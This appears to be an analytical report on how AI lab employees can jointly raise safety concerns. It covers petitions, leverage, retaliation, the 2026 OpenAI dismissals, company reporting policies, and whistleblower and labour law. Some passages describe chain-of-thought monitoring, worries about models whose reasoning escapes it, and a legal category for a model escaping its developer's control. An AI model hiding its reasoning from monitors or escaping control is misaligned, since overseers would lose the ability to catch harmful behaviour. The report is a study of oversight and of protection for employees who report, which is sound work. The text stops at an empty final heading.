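| The writer's own fear or worry about where AI is heading, in the first person | 8 | 11% |
| A claim that AI companies are neglecting safety or adding to the danger | 6 | 9% |
| A description of the writer's own work or career in AI | 6 | 9% |
| A statement of what signing or publishing the petition could achieve | 4 | 6% |
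| A statement that people have a responsibility or owe something to others | 3 | 4% |

These headings cover 31 comments. In the other 39, the writers mostly argue that AI is powerful, fast or in need of governance, and reveal little about themselves. Another reader might classify a few comments differently, but that probably wouldn't change the order of the top headings.

Injustice is less prominent than research on protest would suggest. Six people criticised what AI companies were doing, but only one singled out their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company" was making catastrophe more likely. Far more people said that companies and countries are racing because none of them can safely stop alone. It is hard to be angry about a situation that nobody in particular caused, and the petition encouraged this view of the race by accusing no one. A complaint about one company's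 conduct would presumably attract angrier people.

Fear was more common than blame. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that he was "personally quite scared", and an anonymous colleague was terrified by how poorly prepared society is. Fear is not one of the four motives in the meta-analyses, although it may well lead to some of them.

The four people who wrote about what the petition could achieve mostly expected it to work by showing people how many others agreed. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in the US, in China and at the different labs could see that the others also wanted to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI doubted that the world would negotiate a slowdown in time, but still thought that demonstrating broad agreement was a valuable step. Someone can therefore have little hope for the goal and still believe that joining is worthwhile.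 Signing the petition also took so little effort that nobody needed to expect much from it.

Nobody mentioned that a friend or colleague had asked them to sign, but it may still have happened. People writing for the public give reasons that might persuade their readers, so they have little reason to mention that a teammate sent them the link.

The comments are unrepresentative in other ways too. Only 6% of signatories wrote one. Of the 70 comments, 5 (7%) were anonymous, compared with 24% of all signatures, so the more cautious signatories are underrepresented. About 23% of Meta's signatories commented but only 4% of Anthropic's, so Meta is heavily overrepresented. Employers could read the comments, and nearly all the writers gave their names. Most importantly, everyone in the sample had signed, so the comments can't show whether fear or a sense of duty predicts signing.

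### Do scarce researchers have leverage?

Lab employees have one reason to expect success that most protesters lack, which is that they are hard to replace. The argument that this gives them leverage can be written as a condition for the company to give in:

q × L > K

Here L is what the company would lose if the group left, q is the company's estimate of the probability that the group would leave, and K is the cost of what the group wants. Suppose 20 researchers make a demand, and losing them would cost the lab $1 billion. If executives think there is a 10% chance of a walkout, their expected loss is $100 million. That is enough to get a clause removed from a contract, but not to stop a training run from which the company expects to earn billions.

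A larger group increases L, but q may be harder to raise. Employees who joined for a mission and believe they reduce the danger by staying have in effect signaled that they don't want to leave, which weakens their threat to quit. Employees with an offer from a rival lab can make a more credible threat, although moving to a rival that is racing just as hard may make little sense as a protest.

Past concessions fit this pattern fairly well. The most successful threat was the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, when both L and q were very high. But the letter is a poor precedent for a safety complaint that executives oppose, because the employees were supporting their chief executive against the board. OpenAI gave up little when it retreated over its exit agreements in 2024, and it did so without any organised threat to leave.

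An older case at Google is more encouraging. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI, and some resigned. In response, Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, though it dropped the promise in 2025.

Anthropic made a smaller concession in autumn 2026. Wiblin reports that the company had been privately circulating a draft federal law that would have overridden most of the main state laws on AI. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. As Wiblin understands the revision, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether kill switches exist, but still could not themselves halt the training or use of a dangerous model. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting. It is unclear how many of them had objected before the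 company agreed to the rewrite, so outside critics may deserve most of the credit.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October suggests the opposite. Wiblin says the company fired them in simultaneous meetings and gave each a different reason, and he cites Wall Street Journal reporting that the dismissals resulted from a leak investigation. Whatever the true reason, OpenAI was willing to lose researchers with scarce skills. A company may even think it riskier to keep someone with rare knowledge if that person tends to share it.

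These cases justify some confidence that organised employees can change contracts, policies and individual projects. They don't show that employees can make a lab slow its main research, which many of the most worried employees want. There are too few cases to estimate how often such efforts succeed, and failures are probably missing from the list, since a company has no reason to publicise a demand it quietly refused.

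The leverage may not last, either. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, wrote on the petition's site that AI models were doing more of the work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote that he no longer wrote code and instead gave Claude high-level instructions. If labs come to depend less on their researchers, they will lose less when researchers leave. An employee who stays quiet now to use her influence later may then have less of it.

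## What does joining cost, and whom does the risk keep out?

An employee who thinks a joint complaint could succeed still has to consider what she might lose by joining. That depends on her contract, savings and immigration status as well as on the complaint, so two colleagues with the same concern can face very different risks. The list below draws on ordinary employment practice and individual lab cases, so it can show who has the most to lose but not who declined to join for that reason.

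### What an employee can lose

Employees who are fired lose their salary and, in the United States, often their family's health insurance. Many AI researchers would lose even more in equity. Labs pay them partly in shares that they earn gradually, or "vest", usually over several years, and someone who leaves normally loses any unvested shares. Suppose a lab grants an engineer shares worth $4 million that vest evenly over four years. She loses $3 million if fired after one year, but only $500,000 if fired after three and a half. Recent hires therefore tend to have more to lose than colleagues who joined earlier, unless the lab keeps giving those colleagues new grants.

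Visa holders who are fired for joining can lose the right to stay in the country as well as the job. In the US, a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change to another status or leave. The worker may also have to restart part of an application for permanent residence. Visa holders are probably among the people most likely to stay out of a risky action they agree with, but this is a guess, because the published signature lists don't record immigration status.

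Companies rarely admit to punishing someone for raising a concern, and the reason they give instead can damage the person's reputation. OpenAI accused the safety executive it fired in early 2026 of sexual discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, but any future employer who looks up her name will find it. A reputation for mishandling secrets may be even worse in this field, because every lab and outside evaluator needs people who can keep them. Someone in their first job usually has fewer collaborators who can vouch for them than a well-known researcher does.

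A safety researcher who leaves also loses access to unreleased models, internal data and large amounts of computing power. This loss matters far more to someone who studies the newest models than to someone who studies published ones. The people who study the newest models are also the most likely to have evidence worth reporting.

Legal advice can be expensive, and an employee needs it before she speaks, while she can still choose what to say. Lawrence Lessig represented former OpenAI employees for free, but a group can't count on finding a lawyer who will do that. If a dispute reaches court, the company can afford a long case much more easily than a junior engineer can.

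Retaliation can also start well before dismissal, even when an employee raises a concern internally. Leopold Aschenbrenner shared his memo about weak security with OpenAI's board. He says, in an account summarised by thezvi, that the company's human resources department gave him an official warning for it.

### Finding another job

These losses are smaller for people who can quickly find similar work. In January 2026 Mira Murati fired Barret Zoph, her co-founder at the start-up Thinking Machines, and reportedly told staff that the reason was "unethical conduct". That same day, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote to her staff about hiring him (Fortune, 2026). Zoph wasn't a whistleblower, and Simo said the move had been in preparation for weeks. But his case suggests that a sought-after researcher accused of misconduct can move to a new job without any time out of work.

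Critics of the labs have found jobs too. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who signed the 2024 Right to Warn letter by name, were both working at Anthropic two years later. They are prominent and had left OpenAI before they signed, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to an unknown engineer fired by a lab.

Contracts can also delay a return to work. Former Google DeepMind employees said that six-month bans on joining a competitor were common in Britain and that some senior researchers had agreed to a year, according to *Η Google πληρώνει υπαλλήλους στην ΑΙ για να μην εργάζονται*, Liberal.gr's Greek summary of Business Insider's reporting. Google keeps paying people during this time, so the main loss is time away from a fast-changing field.

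When employees can easily find new jobs, they risk less by joining a coalition, but they also lose less by resigning, so the coalition benefits less than one might expect. Suppose changing jobs would cost an employee $1 million, mostly in lost equity, and joining a complaint carries a 20% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss is $200,000 if she joins and $1 million if she resigns. If a rival lab then offers to replace most of her equity, so that changing jobs costs only $100,000, her expected loss from joining falls by $180,000 to $20,000, while her loss from resigning falls by $900,000 to $100,000. An employee who mainly wants to stop contributing to something she thinks is wrong may then find it simpler to resign than to organise. The example ignores the damage dismissal would do to her reputation, which would make resigning even more attractive by comparison.

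Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff working on the risks of highly advanced AI had left, and he described people giving up individually, without coordinating. Some people speak out after leaving, and former employees supplied most of the names on the Right to Warn letter. But a researcher who quietly moves to another lab can no longer join a staff memo to the old lab's board.

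### What people predict they would do

Colleagues may answer wrongly when an organiser asks whether they would join, because people are poor at predicting this. In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter told them about a sensory deprivation study in which earlier participants had panicked and hallucinated. He then asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement persuading others to take part, without mentioning the dangers. While he was out of the room, the student could report the study to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox.

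The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do themselves.

| Response | Students who predicted it | Students who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement and did not report | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused to write it but did not report | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

Nearly two-thirds of students thought they would report the study, but fewer than one in ten did. Nobody in the experiment had a job, a visa or shares to lose, so fear of serious retaliation can't explain the gap. Most apparently found it hard to defy a person in authority who expected them to cooperate. A lab employee has weeks to think about a memo and colleagues to discuss it with, which may help, but she also has much more to lose.

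Nine of the fourteen students who reported the study had first written the statement. A colleague at a lab who goes along with a decision in a meeting may also be willing to report it later.

Research on real workplaces also finds that people's intentions to report are an unreliable guide to whether they do. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 26 samples with 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. A survey that asks lab employees if they would blow the whistle could therefore give a misleading picture of who will, and an organiser should expect fewer colleagues to sign than say they would.

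Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also looked at which whistleblowers suffer retaliation, and found that the best predictor is probably the setting, including how much support they have from supervisors. If the same is true of AI labs, an employee can learn more about her risk from how managers treated the last person who complained than from her own record or the strength of her case.

Risk and cost also keep out different people. In *The Costs and Risks of Social Activism* (1991), Gregory Wiltfang and Doug McAdam studied the American sanctuary movement, whose members sheltered refugees from Central America in the 1980s. Some members mainly gave their time. Others broke the law, and in 1986 an Arizona jury convicted eight of the movement's workers. Wiltfang and McAdam found that different factors predicted how much people gave and how much danger they accepted.

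By analogy, a researcher with three small children and American citizenship may sign a complaint but have no time to help write it. A colleague who is single and on a visa may spend every evening checking the evidence but refuse to sign. Organisers who ask only for signatures will lose the second person, even though she could do useful work in the background.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, on "chain-of-thought monitoring", which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts in order to catch bad behaviour. According to the three researchers' letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Wang later coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular.

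Over the summer the three were worried about new designs for models that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. After OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets. The OpenAI employees who wrote the proposal fit the definition of a safety-reporting coalition, although nobody seems to have called them one.

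Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated July's hack of Hugging Face. He complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni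 said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October, the same day the first press report appeared. Korbak said a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Each researcher has described a different explanation from the company.

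| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

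The three published their letter on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information and said they didn't know who was. They also mentioned a rumour about a "shared board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement, which *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) prints in full. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but the company has not said publicly what the misconduct was.

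The two sides disagree mainly about whether the three researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and why OpenAI dismissed them. Neither disputes that the three had openly criticised the direction of AI development, or that Korbak used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. This is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless the company objected to something she did with the access.

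The evidence on the motive is mixed. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models. This is plausible, because the reasons given shifted and nothing was put in writing. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors add that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI signed an accord promising to work with outside evaluators. But the leak investigation had begun before the accord, and OpenAI kept many other employees who had criticised the pace of AI development.

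OpenAI may also have discovered a serious breach that it can't describe without exposing private or secret information. Or its investigators may have sincerely misjudged ordinary contact with an auditor. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as later saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". The two sides' published accounts don't settle which explanation is right, and several could be partly true.

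Whatever the motive, the case makes it harder for anyone organising a group to decide whether to keep messages. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and employees planning a complaint would have good reasons to use them, since saved messages may give investigators a list of everyone involved. But he and Balesni say OpenAI leaders cited the messages as a reason for firing them, and employees who delete messages may look as if they had something to hide.

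### What is known of the effect on colleagues

Korbak said the three had heard from former colleagues who were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company, but it is believable. Korbak and colleagues argued in the letter that if people can now be fired for conduct that was normal a month earlier, everyone else has to guess what is allowed.

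The public silence of OpenAI's staff is consistent with this. Employees of several labs spoke out within days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. But after the October dismissals, thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, while people at OpenAI had not commented. Fear may explain the difference, but employees may also have kept quiet because they couldn't tell whether the accusations were true, or because they knew something that outsiders did not.

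The researchers had asked OpenAI to set out rules for how employees may work with external safety organisations. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI said that many of its researchers already did so productively, but it gave no rules. Without them, an employee has only the company's assurance that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns, and OpenAI would presumably offer that assurance whether or not it was true.

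The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that these are short pilots in which the assessors can't read the company's Slack and can talk to only some employees. All three dismissed researchers regard this limited access as a retreat from Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators access like that of an employee. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, negotiations over access already looked far from that promise, so the dismissals may not have caused the retreat.

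Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. An employee who tells an assessor about a problem may therefore take a risk without knowing whether the public will ever hear of it. After the Wall Street Journal's report, Wang said she feared that staff would not dare to tell the auditors the truth, according to The Hans India.

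### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC she had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries. She said that under her contract she was "not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life" and that people feared retaliation.

The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, posted the text of the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said he had formally complained about the clause in September and that nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

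Liguori's interview prompted current employees in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. Two spoke to The Washington Post but would not give their names. One of them doubted that the clause was enforceable and said that, if it wasn't, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

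On 30 October, nine days after the interview, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" removed from new hires' contracts the part of the clause that applies after employment. Existing contracts stayed the same, and so did the restriction on criticising Google while working there.

The employees probably prompted the first change, because NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that the executive was responding to their discussion. It is less clear that they prompted the second, since Google didn't say when it had rewritten the contracts. The employees still want Google to remove the clause from existing agreements, which makes sense because a later executive could withdraw an informal promise much more easily than Google could change a signed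 contract.

Liguori had resigned over military contracts, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that she set out to organise her colleagues, but she gave them a clause to look for in their own contracts. They could check for it in a few minutes, in private, and without agreeing with her about the military. Employees who found the clause had a grievance of their own, and they could see from the discussion that dozens of others cared about it too.

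### When retaliation deters and when it recruits

Brian Martin, who studies how people respond to injustice, argues in *Justice Ignited* (2007) that an attack can backfire if enough people hear about it and think it unjust. Attackers who expect a backlash therefore try to hide what they did, discredit the target or offer a more acceptable explanation. Martin's main cases include massacres and a police beating, so the idea applies to labs only by analogy. But it helps explain why the October dismissals seem to have affected colleagues so differently from the two contract disputes.

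DeepMind employees didn't have to trust Kirsch, because they could read their own contracts. In OpenAI's 2024 scandal over its exit agreements, former employees who had signed could also read theirs, and sympathisers contacted Kokotajlo. By contrast, an OpenAI employee who suspects that the company fired Wang on a pretext can't check. If she defends Wang publicly and OpenAI later produces damning evidence, she will look foolish or disloyal. An accusation without details may discourage support more effectively than a detailed one, because nobody can refute it.

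The number of people the measure affects also matters. A clause in many contracts gives each of those employees a personal reason to object, and a company can hardly fire them all for asking about it. If it dismisses three people, everyone else still has a job to protect. The colleagues most like the dismissed employees have the most reason to be angry but also the most reason to be careful, since they may have had similar conversations with outsiders.

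Unclear rules spread the fear further. If OpenAI had told staff only not to use Signal with auditors, they could comply and keep raising concerns. As long as they don't know which conduct was the problem, cautious staff may avoid outside organisations altogether.

Retaliation can deter employees and also mobilise people outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* notes that the October firings attracted lawmakers' attention. The firings also gave campaigners a new example to use. Wang called on OpenAI's employees to take a stand. Pamela Mishkin, who had announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September, warned employees at every lab that their company could fire them at any moment, and ended with "call me!" Nobody has published how many employees called her. The firings may also have contributed to the growing interest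 in labour organisation by November, but so may Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents.

The same punishment can also affect two colleagues in opposite ways. A researcher who is furious about the dismissals and has already sold her shares may join a group she had avoided, while an equally angry new hire on a visa may stop answering the organiser's messages. If this is common, retaliation will leave a coalition with richer, more senior members who have less to lose, and managers may wrongly conclude that junior staff don't share the concern.

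## Which channels and laws protect employees who act together?

Company policy, whistleblower law and labour law may protect employees who report a danger together. A company policy is only a promise by the employer. Whistleblower laws protect people who disclose certain information to certain recipients, and mostly treat each person separately. Labour law protects employees' right to act together, but usually only over their working conditions.

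No court appears to have applied any of these rules to a joint safety report by AI lab employees, so a lawyer advising them has to reason from the wording of the rules and by analogy with cases about nurses, machinists and television technicians.

### What the labs have published

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report concerns to a manager, human resources, or the legal or compliance team, or use an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. According to the policy, OpenAI has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, and the compliance team can ask follow-up questions through the hotline.

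OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. If someone reports misconduct, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and normally sends an update within 30 days. If someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team reviews it with experts, but under the policy this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may decide that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or pass it on to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. A researcher who uses the hotline therefore can't be sure that any director will hear about her concern. It's also unclear which procedure applies to a skipped safety test, because the policy treats intentional violations of safety rules as misconduct but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main set of safety rules, as a safety concern.

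The policy doesn't prohibit several people from filing one report together, but it doesn't describe how to do so. It forbids retaliation against anyone who helps another person raise a concern, which should cover a colleague who checks the evidence without signing the report.

Organising the group may be riskier than filing the report. The policy's examples of misconduct include using non-approved communication channels and leaking to the media, and it asks staff to report misconduct they notice. Private messages were part of OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it dismissed in October. Managers are also expected to escalate issues promptly, so a manager may feel obliged to report what colleagues tell her when they invite her to join a group.

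Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes Anthropic as the second major AI company to reveal how it handles internal whistleblowing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. AIWI points out that the policy Anthropic published covers only the anonymous channel and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. The published policy is written for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use it.

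People who report a breach to Anthropic use a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX, and get a random password that lets them return to answer questions. Several people could share one password to file a joint report, even if Anthropic has no procedure for joint reports.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) that Google DeepMind had not published a separate whistleblowing policy by November 2025. Google DeepMind relied on internal policies and on Google's public Code of Conduct, which forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. Meta's code of conduct mentioned a whistleblower policy, but the institute could not find it.

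The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces AI companies' answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they accept anonymous reports with technical safeguards, and that the people handling reports can investigate senior managers without asking permission. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies cover misleading statements to regulators, the public or outside evaluators. OpenAI did not select that option.

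At least one of these answers overstates the protection in the policy it describes. The institute asked whether companies protect employees who go to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "Full", but added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The 2026 policy also names only public bodies as outside authorities. An employee who relied on the "Full" answer and called a journalist could be committing misconduct under the policy.

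Even a generous policy may be hard to enforce. AIWI says that internal policies usually give employees no rights they can claim in court, and that most US technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will. It also cites research showing that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't show this, because it doesn't account for how many people report internally. If 95% of all whistleblowers reported internally, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would mean they faced less than half the risk that the others did.

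### Do employees know and trust these channels?

AIWI and Coventry University have been running an anonymous online survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers which concerns employees could raise, what stops people from speaking up, and how they would disclose a problem. No results appear to be public yet.

The sample won't be random. Any employee of the six companies can take part, and those who already distrust their employer may be more likely to answer questions from a whistleblowing organisation. AIWI tries to screen out impostors partly through how it recruits respondents and partly by asking about details that only insiders would know. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These may be different kinds of data, but the apparent contradiction could easily deter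 a cautious employee.

AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders, and found that many did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. Readers can't tell how common this is without knowing how many people AIWI interviewed or how it chose them.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions apply to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

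Only a "covered employee" gets the new protections. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably excludes an engineer who trains the same models and happens to see the test results. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September, less than four weeks before the bill became law.

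A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

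Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. But SB 53 also protects employees who report violations of its own safety rules, which may be more useful in practice. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a lab skips a test it promised in its framework, an employee can report that the lab broke the law without having to show that 50 people were in danger.

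She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists aren't on the list. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the reporting employee every month and share the disclosures with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. This guarantees that covered employees' reports reach the board, whereas OpenAI's policy leaves that decision to its compliance team.

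An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to halt it while the case continues, and can recover her legal fees if she wins. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

SB 53 doesn't mention joint reports, so each member of a group presumably has to qualify for protection separately. If one member ran a test and the others believe her, they may all have "reasonable cause" to think she is right, but no court has decided how much an employee may rely on a colleague. Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to halt retaliation must consider its chilling effect on other covered employees.

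Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older provision, protects other employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to an employee who can investigate it. SB 53 explicitly preserves this protection for employees who report violations of its own rules. The training engineer is therefore protected if she reports that her company broke its published framework, but has much less protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

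From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on reports made by covered employees. Until then, it will be hard to tell whether anyone uses the law.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would remove much of this difference between employees. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. Sayidali and colleagues explain that it would protect someone who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if no one had broken a law. Existing federal protections for private-sector workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only violations of the law.

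In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the act in the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the act was still pending, so employees who report now can't rely on it.

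### Europe and Britain

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act, under Article 87 of the act. The act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models, so skipping a safety evaluation could be a reportable breach. Each country implements the directive through its own law, so details vary.

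European law protects groups better than SB 53 does because it covers some people who don't make the report themselves. They include facilitators, who confidentially help someone report, and colleagues who could suffer retaliation because of their connection to the person reporting. Employees also can't sign these rights away in a contract.

The directive protects people who go to the press only under certain conditions. They are protected if they have already reported to the authorities, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. They are also protected if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success.

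OpenAI summarises these conditions in an appendix to its policy, but describes the first as having reported "internally and/or to a competent authority". This implies that an unanswered internal report is enough. It isn't enough under the directive, so an employee who relied on the summary could go to a journalist too soon.

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any part of an agreement between an employer and a current or former worker that would prevent the worker from making a "protected disclosure". For a disclosure to qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a broken legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or another problem listed in the Act.

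Section 43J would therefore override Google DeepMind's lifetime clause if a former employee properly reported a dangerous model. It would not help a former employee who only criticised Google's military contracts as immoral, without disclosing information about one of the listed problems. People who doubt that a lifetime ban is enforceable may still be right, but they would need a different legal argument.

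### Labour law protects the group

Whistleblower protection depends on what an employee disclosed and to whom. The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", which lawyers call concerted activity, even if they have no union. In one case, seven machine-shop workers without a union walked out because their workplace was freezing, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. The Supreme Court sided with the workers in 1962.

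A group of AI researchers could write to executives about understaffing on the safety team, and the company could not lawfully fire them for it. They would also be protected when discussing the letter beforehand and asking colleagues to sign. Most whistleblower laws don't protect this kind of recruiting, because their protection starts with a disclosure, which the group may not yet have made.

The act does not protect supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who, whatever their title, can use independent judgement to hire, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct others, or to effectively recommend such decisions. In many labs, experienced researchers lead small teams, and it may be hard to say in advance which of them count as supervisors. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. The act therefore usually does not stop companies from firing the senior people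 whose names would most help a group.

Even ordinary employees are protected only if their action is connected to their working conditions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that workers may try to improve these conditions by appealing to legislators or the public, but that some causes are too remote from them to be protected. Two health-care cases show where the limit may lie. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled that nursing-home employees who called a state hotline about dangerous heat were not protected, because they were concerned only about the residents. But in 1980 a federal court upheld protection for a hospital nurse who helped write a critical report to an accreditation body, which also covered staffing and other conditions that affected nurses at work.

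Researchers who complain only that a model could harm the public resemble the nursing-home employees. Researchers who complain that managers pressured them to approve it, or gave them three days for a three-week test, are closer to the nurse. Oddly, the law gives less protection to people with a more selfless motive. A group therefore has a practical reason to describe how a safety problem affects its members' own work, provided the description is true.

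Employees can discuss their pay, treatment and safety at work with each other and with journalists, but acting together doesn't entitle them to publish trade secrets. They can also lose their legal protection if they publicly attack their employer's products. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets that criticised their station's programmes but didn't mention their pay dispute with it.

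### Five researchers and a skipped test

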